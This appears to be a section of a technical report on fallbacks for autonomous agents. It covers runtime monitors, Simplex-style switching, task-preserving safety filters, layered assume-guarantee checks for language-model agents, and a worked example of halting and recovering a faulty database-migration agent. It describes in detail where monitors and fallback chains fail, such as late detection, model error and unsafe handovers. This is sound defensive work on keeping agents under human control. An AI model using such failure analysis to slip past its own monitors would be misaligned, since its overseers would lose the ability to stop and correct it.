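Being able to return does not guarantee progress, since the drone could circle one beacon forever. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives a minimal example with two states, 0 and 1. The goal is to reach state 1 eventually, and one action is always enough to do so. A policy that stays in state 0 forever keeps the goal reachable but never reaches it.

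One filter protects a whole task specification by using a countdown timer that forces the system to reach the goal before time runs out. In a test with a small drone, a filter for safety alone kept the drone safe but let it violate its task specification, whereas the new filter kept it safe and made it meet the specification. The theory assumes that each action has a single outcome.

The argument from competence applies again, however, when the task has a deadline. If the primary controller keeps delaying, the filter eventually has to switch to a policy that reaches the goal. Such a policy is available to So and colleagues because they can compute the best action in every state. For an open-ended task, the policy would need to be roughly as competent as the agent. A fallback with modest skills can therefore preserve the chance of finishing, but a fallback can guarantee completion only if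 it, or something it can call on, can do the task.

### Checking whether the mission is still possible

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) built a monitor that protects both the car and its mission. The mission is to pass required checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach a goal within a fuel budget. Before the car executes a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or the mission could no longer succeed. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

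They tested the monitor in a driving simulator with faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, in 108 runs for each method.

| Protection | Missions completed | Infeasible missions detected | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Checks the mission's current state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Predicts driving safety and the mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

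Ordinary Simplex made no difference because a car can skip a checkpoint without coming near another vehicle. Checking only the current state detected many problems, but too late to save any more missions. Predicting further ahead raised the mission success rate from 52% with one step to 72% with four, but eight steps raised it only to 73%. The four-step monitor also rejected 8% of feasible commands in runs without faults.

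In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback activated but the car still did not complete its mission. In 24 of them, the car also failed the driving-safety requirements, so the fallback of slowing down in lane was not reliably safe either. Tsai and Hariri recommend stronger recovery control and replanning, which would make the fallback more capable but harder to verify.

The method depends on a model of the car and a complete list of what the mission requires. A monitor for the migration could use a similar list: every order exists somewhere, the old database is still available, and enough time remains. For an unfamiliar task, somebody has to write the list first, and defining when the task is still feasible may be as hard as defining failure.

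### Dividing the task into parts

No single narrow system can finish every task, but a collection of them can cover many. Each part of the migration has a plausible fallback. A script can repeat the copying, one call can send new orders back to the old database, the mail service can hold the email, and another script can check the databases before a deletion. Companies could build such collections for the kinds of work they do often.

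However, faults also occur between the parts. The agent can copy the records and redirect new orders correctly, but still strand the twelve orders that arrive between those two steps. Somebody also has to divide the task and recognise which part is under way. In an unfamiliar task, that may be the agent itself, which may have misunderstood the task.

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related limit in robotics, where software generates a supervisor that decides which of a robot's capabilities to run next. Under the paper's preferred formulation, the supervisor must repeatedly either reach its goal or observe that a capability has not completed. If the robot's gripper failed at every attempt, the supervisor could meet this requirement forever without finishing the task. The task is guaranteed to finish only if capabilities fail a finite number of times.

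Dividing the task still weakens the argument considerably. Even if the whole task needs an agent's competence, most of its parts may not. A person then has to handle only the parts that lack a fallback, provided somebody has checked how the parts fit together.

### Fallbacks in sequence

A company can also use several fallbacks in sequence, for example restricting the agent, pausing it, calling a human and then undoing the damage. Each fallback has its own recoverable region, and its guarantee holds only if the system starts inside that region, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes for safety filters in general. At each handover, the system must therefore be inside the next fallback's region.

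*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to state that requirement for language-model agents. It divides safety checks among three layers. The first checks a plan against the user's intent and the rules, the second checks whether the system is certified for the current situation, and the third monitors the plan's execution. Each layer has a contract made up of an assumption and a guarantee, and one layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. When one is closed for a clinical procedure, the second layer blocks only that visit, so the robot can still do the rest of its job.

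The proposal concerns checks on a plan, but contracts suit a sequence of fallbacks too. Let Aᵢ be the states from which fallback i works, and Gᵢ the states in which it may leave the world. The sequence requires

Gᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ₊₁ for every i,

which means that every state in Gᵢ must also be in Aᵢ₊₁. Gᵢ has to include the states in which fallback i breaks off halfway, because the next fallback often takes over for exactly that reason. The last fallback must leave a state that stays safe without further help. Engineers should therefore plan the sequence backwards, starting from that final state.

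Jäger and colleagues tested a design they call multi-candidate Simplex, which can switch between fallbacks, on their delivery robot. The robot had to stay within one metre of its path. One fallback was safe from a wider region, and the other recovered faster. The robot could switch from the first to the second only when its predicted state was inside the second's certified region. In 1,000 simulated runs with an exact model, the robot never strayed more than 0.97 metres from its path. Having both fallbacks also let the primary controller drive slightly further from the path before a fallback had to act.

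The real robot did worse. When the monitor predicted half a second ahead, each fallback was safe alone, but with both in use the robot left the one-metre margin three times in 43 interventions. This happened when it switched directly to the faster-recovering controller during a recovery. Predicting three quarters of a second ahead eliminated these violations. A slightly wrong model can therefore make it unsafe to switch between two fallbacks that are each safe alone, even for a robot whose state is just two numbers.

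The risk of failure also grows with each added stage. Bensalem and colleagues use the chain rule to calculate the chance that every stage works, multiplying each stage's chance of working given that the earlier ones worked. If that chance is 95% for each of four stages, the chance that all four work is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that reliably estimating these probabilities for language-model agents remains an open problem, and that a new model requires new estimates. They also acknowledge that their architecture does not address task performance, since a layer could meet its contract by blocking every action.

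### The migration from alarm to recovery

Suppose an alarm goes off at 6 p.m. on a Friday, just after the migration agent has redirected new orders. Twelve orders are stranded in the old database, and the shop has 72 hours to process them. The sequence could run as follows:

1. **Restrict.** A script cancels the agent's scheduled jobs, and a filter blocks irreversible calls. The agent copies the twelve orders into a holding table. If it breaks off after seven, the old database still has all twelve, and a script can copy the rest by order number.
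2. **Pause.** The program stops the agent's loop. The staff can see new orders in the new database, so only the twelve have a deadline that the pause could break.
3. **Call a human.** The engineer arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, with nine hours left, and reads a record that ordinary code has compiled from both databases.
4. **Undo.** The engineer tries to return the shop to the old database.

The last handover fails because, at 40 orders a day, about 105 orders have reached the new database over the weekend. Restoring the backup would erase them along with the twelve, and directing new orders back to the old database would leave the 105 behind in the new one. The pause kept the twelve orders safe but left the system in a state where a simple undo no longer works. The engineer can still release the twelve orders from the holding table and continue the migration, but only with enough skill and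 before 6 p.m.

It works better to redirect new orders before pausing the agent. At 6 p.m. on Friday, before any order has reached the new database, a script can confirm that the old database has every order and direct new ones back there. The staff can then process all the orders as usual, including the twelve. The program can pause the agent for as long as necessary, because the shop now runs as it did before step 3. On Monday, the engineer or a repaired agent copies the missing records and repeats step 3.

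Only the last stage in this sequence is able to finish the migration. The script only has to recognise when one call can be undone, and the pause only has to keep things as they are. If orders have already reached the new database, the script must leave the setting alone and the program must call the engineer at once, because the deadline for the twelve orders still applies.

### The five candidates compared

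The table compares the fallbacks as if a company used each one on its own. If the company uses them in sequence, each stage has to establish the condition listed under "Where it is safe" for the next stage.

| Fallback | What it assumes | Where it is safe | Can the task resume? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting the agent | Somebody will deal with unfinished work in time | Where the world stays acceptable without the agent | Often, if reliable records show what the agent did | Half-finished work causes harm while nobody acts |
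| Reverting to an earlier version | The earlier model or checkpoint lacks the fault and fits the present state of the world | Where the fault lies in the model or conversation and its outside effects need no repair | Yes, if the earlier version has the skill and accurate records | The agent repeats a payment or relies on outdated facts |
| Restricting the agent to reversible actions | The filter classifies calls correctly and the undo works | Where the undo takes effect before any harm and no irreversible step is urgent | In part, until an irreversible step needs approval | Somebody acts on a change before the undo |
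| Handing the task to a human | A person has the time, understanding, skill and authority | Where the situation stays safe until the person has corrected it | Yes, if the person can do the work | Too many agents need help at once, or the person misses the fault |
| Switching to a second policy | Engineers have verified the policy, or a monitor can predict the effects of its plans | In narrow domains, or in software that engineers can copy and simulate | Yes, sometimes without a pause | The policy takes over too late or the prediction is wrong |
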